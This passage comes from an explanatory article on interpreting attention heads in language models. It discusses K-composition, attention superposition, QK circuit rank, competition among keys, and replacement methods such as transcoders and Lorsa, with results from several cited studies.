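The evidence for this chain is that the features match. A more direct test would remove what the earlier head writes at "a" and check whether the later head still attends there. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents methods for identifying such connections, in which attention heads respond to low-dimensional features that components write into a token.

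The "Aunt Sally" prompt also involves K-composition, because an earlier head has to mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Kamath and colleagues examined the heads that carry information from "Aunt" to "Sally" and found query features for first names interacting with key features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". This step therefore seems to depend partly on meaning, whereas descriptions of induction usually assign it to a previous-token head, which attends by position. Kamath and colleagues did not study the effect of position, however.

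### Behaviours spread over several heads

Several heads in a layer may also produce a behaviour together, with each head contributing to other behaviours as well. Researchers call this attention superposition. An attribution for any one of these heads would then explain only part of the behaviour.

A head can be polysemantic without being in superposition. A neuron in a feedforward block writes in only one direction, so if it serves two purposes, later layers can distinguish them only by using the outputs of other neurons. A head can write in many directions, so the line width head could keep years and line breaks distinct without relying on other heads.

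Luger and colleagues suspect that attention superposition exists, but in May 2026 they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. They would accept as an example a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several heads are viewed together. The boundary heads from the line-breaking study don't qualify, because each makes sense on its own.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found a behaviour that spans several heads in a small four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split the model's weight matrices into simple parts, trained so that only a few matter on any input and removing any combination of the others does little harm. A single part can span all the heads in a layer. They then broke attention scores down into contributions from pairs of these parts, much as QK attribution does with pairs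 of features.

One head in the model gives around 60% of its attention to the previous token, and most other heads in its layer also attend to recent tokens to some extent. A single part of the query matrix seems to produce this attention in all of them. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed that part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing other parts of the query matrix made no visible difference. The heads seem to copy mostly different information from the previous token, so they are not simply redundant.

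Whether this is superposition depends on the definition. Bushnaq and colleagues use the term only for layers with more behaviours than heads. The example doesn't meet Luger and colleagues' standard either, because the pattern is easy to recognise in one head alone. Someone who viewed only that head would label it correctly but miss the other heads' contribution.

### Heads that match in many ways at once

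A head with a single function can still be too complicated to describe briefly. In a prompt where the aunt's name is "Mary Sue", Kamath and colleagues found two separate matches in the same heads. A query feature for "Mary" interacted with a key feature for "the token after Mary", and query features for the name of an aunt or uncle interacted with key features for the same thing. Interactions between the two pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", were weak.

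A QK circuit of rank 1 can't do this. It assigns one number to each query feature and one to each key feature, and multiplies them:

| | Key: token after "Mary" (2) | Key: name of an aunt or uncle (3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Query: "Mary" (2)** | 4 | 6 |
| **Query: name of an aunt or uncle (1)** | 2 | 3 |

If both matches are strong, at least one cross term must be too. Two independent matches therefore require a rank of at least 2. A head in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model can have a rank of up to 128. Luger and colleagues hope that most behaviours need only two to six dimensions, but they think some may need almost all of them, and suggest the answer selection head as a candidate.

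In *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to reproduce attention patterns with pairs of query and key features of rank 1. They struggled to match the patterns closely with a reasonable number of active features. In almost every version, roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match, and adding more features didn't help. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead looks for groups of a few dimensions that represent a property such as semantic category. Its method also measures how much of the attention score these groups leave unexplained.

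### Competition among keys

QK attribution explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Suppose a head gives token A a score of 8, token B a score of 5 and a sink a score of 3:

| | A | B | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight if A is in the text | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Weight if A is missing | – | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The head follows the rule "attend to A if it is there, and otherwise to B". But the QK attribution for B is the same whether or not A is there, so it can't reveal the rule. Luger and colleagues have studied only one pair of tokens at a time and don't know how common such rules are. Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but they have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter.

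Whether a head is dormant also depends on competition between scores. If neither A nor B were in the text, the sink would get nearly all the weight, even though its score would be the same. To explain why a head is dormant at a token, we would have to explain why every score except the sink's is low.

### Replacing heads with simpler units

If heads are the wrong units for understanding attention, one option is to train a replacement for the attention layer that consists of simpler ones. Three methods do this, at least in part:

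| Method | One unit | Where its attention pattern comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output sparse autoencoder | A feature in the layer's output | The original heads |
| Multi-token transcoder | A feature that moves from one token to another | A fixed mixture of the original heads' patterns |
| Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) | A small head that writes in one direction | New QK circuits, each shared by a group of units |

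An attention-output sparse autoencoder takes the heads' output as its input, so it can't explain why they attended where they did. Jermyn and colleagues add that different heads can contribute to the same feature on different prompts. The feature's activation also shows which token was attending, but not which token the information came from. They found these features moderately useful in attribution graphs, but often easy to guess from the rest of the graph.

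A multi-token transcoder shows both ends of the connection. It detects features at each source token, moves each feature's activation to later tokens using a fixed mixture of the original attention patterns, and adds the feature's direction there. Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Mixtures can have negative parts, and many features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one.

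They also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. They consider this moderate evidence of attention superposition. But a mixture of patterns is more flexible than a single pattern, so it might fit better even without superposition. Multi-token transcoders take the original patterns as given, so they can't explain how those patterns arise.

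He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, introduced Lorsa, which learns its own attention patterns. In Llama-3.1-8B, it replaces the 32 heads of each layer with about 32,000 units, of which 128 are active at each token. Each unit copies only a single number $v_j$ from each token, so its activation is

$$z_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

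A display can show the products $a_{ij}v_j$ instead of the attention weights. This avoids the problem of bright cells that contribute almost nothing.

For the prompt "36+62=", He et al. found six units that together identify the two numbers. Three respond to the first number: one when it is between 27 and 43, one when it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and one when it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. The other three identify 62 in a similar way.

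They also traced the units of a smaller model, Pythia-160M, back to its original heads. About half of the units got at least 90% of their output from one head, a quarter needed two heads, and the rest needed three or more. The same paper says elsewhere that only about 25% of the units span several heads, so the share that does is uncertain. Both figures describe the trained replacement, and the original model may organise its behaviours differently.

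Lorsa's attention patterns are still hard to explain. Its QK circuits have as many dimensions as the original ones, and in Llama-3.1-8B each circuit serves 128 units, which may have little in common. In one test, Lorsa failed to reproduce about 11% of the variation in a layer's output, or 12.4% when it kept the original QK weights. The version with its own QK weights therefore attends somewhat differently from the original, and could produce the right output for different reasons. Most of the units are inactive. Early attempts to find Q- or K-composition among them failed, although He and colleagues traced an induction circuit in a separate two-layer model.

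All three methods give each unit a single output direction, so a behaviour that copies many different things splits into many units. For induction, He and colleagues list separate Lorsa units for "you", last names, abbreviations and Italian text, where a single description might cover all four. Giving each unit a larger fixed number of directions may not solve this, because when Jermyn and colleagues grouped features by the heads that carry them, the groups varied smoothly in size, with no sign of a typical number of directions.

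Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine Lorsa units with transcoders, which replace the feedforward blocks. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changed the model itself, giving GPT-2 extra training to make its attention sparse. In one example, five heads then accounted for 80% of the total attribution, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. Findings about the retrained model may not apply to the original.

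*Legible-by-Construction* (July 2026) proposes designing attention so that people can read what a head copies. It treats where a head attends as a solved problem, because anyone can plot the attention map. The weight from "Ivory" to "a" is a counterexample, since the map shows the weight but not the Zambian feature behind it.

Luger and colleagues suggest testing the three replacement methods on a few early heads that people already understand. The line width head would be a good choice, because a successful method should produce separate units for its three known behaviours.
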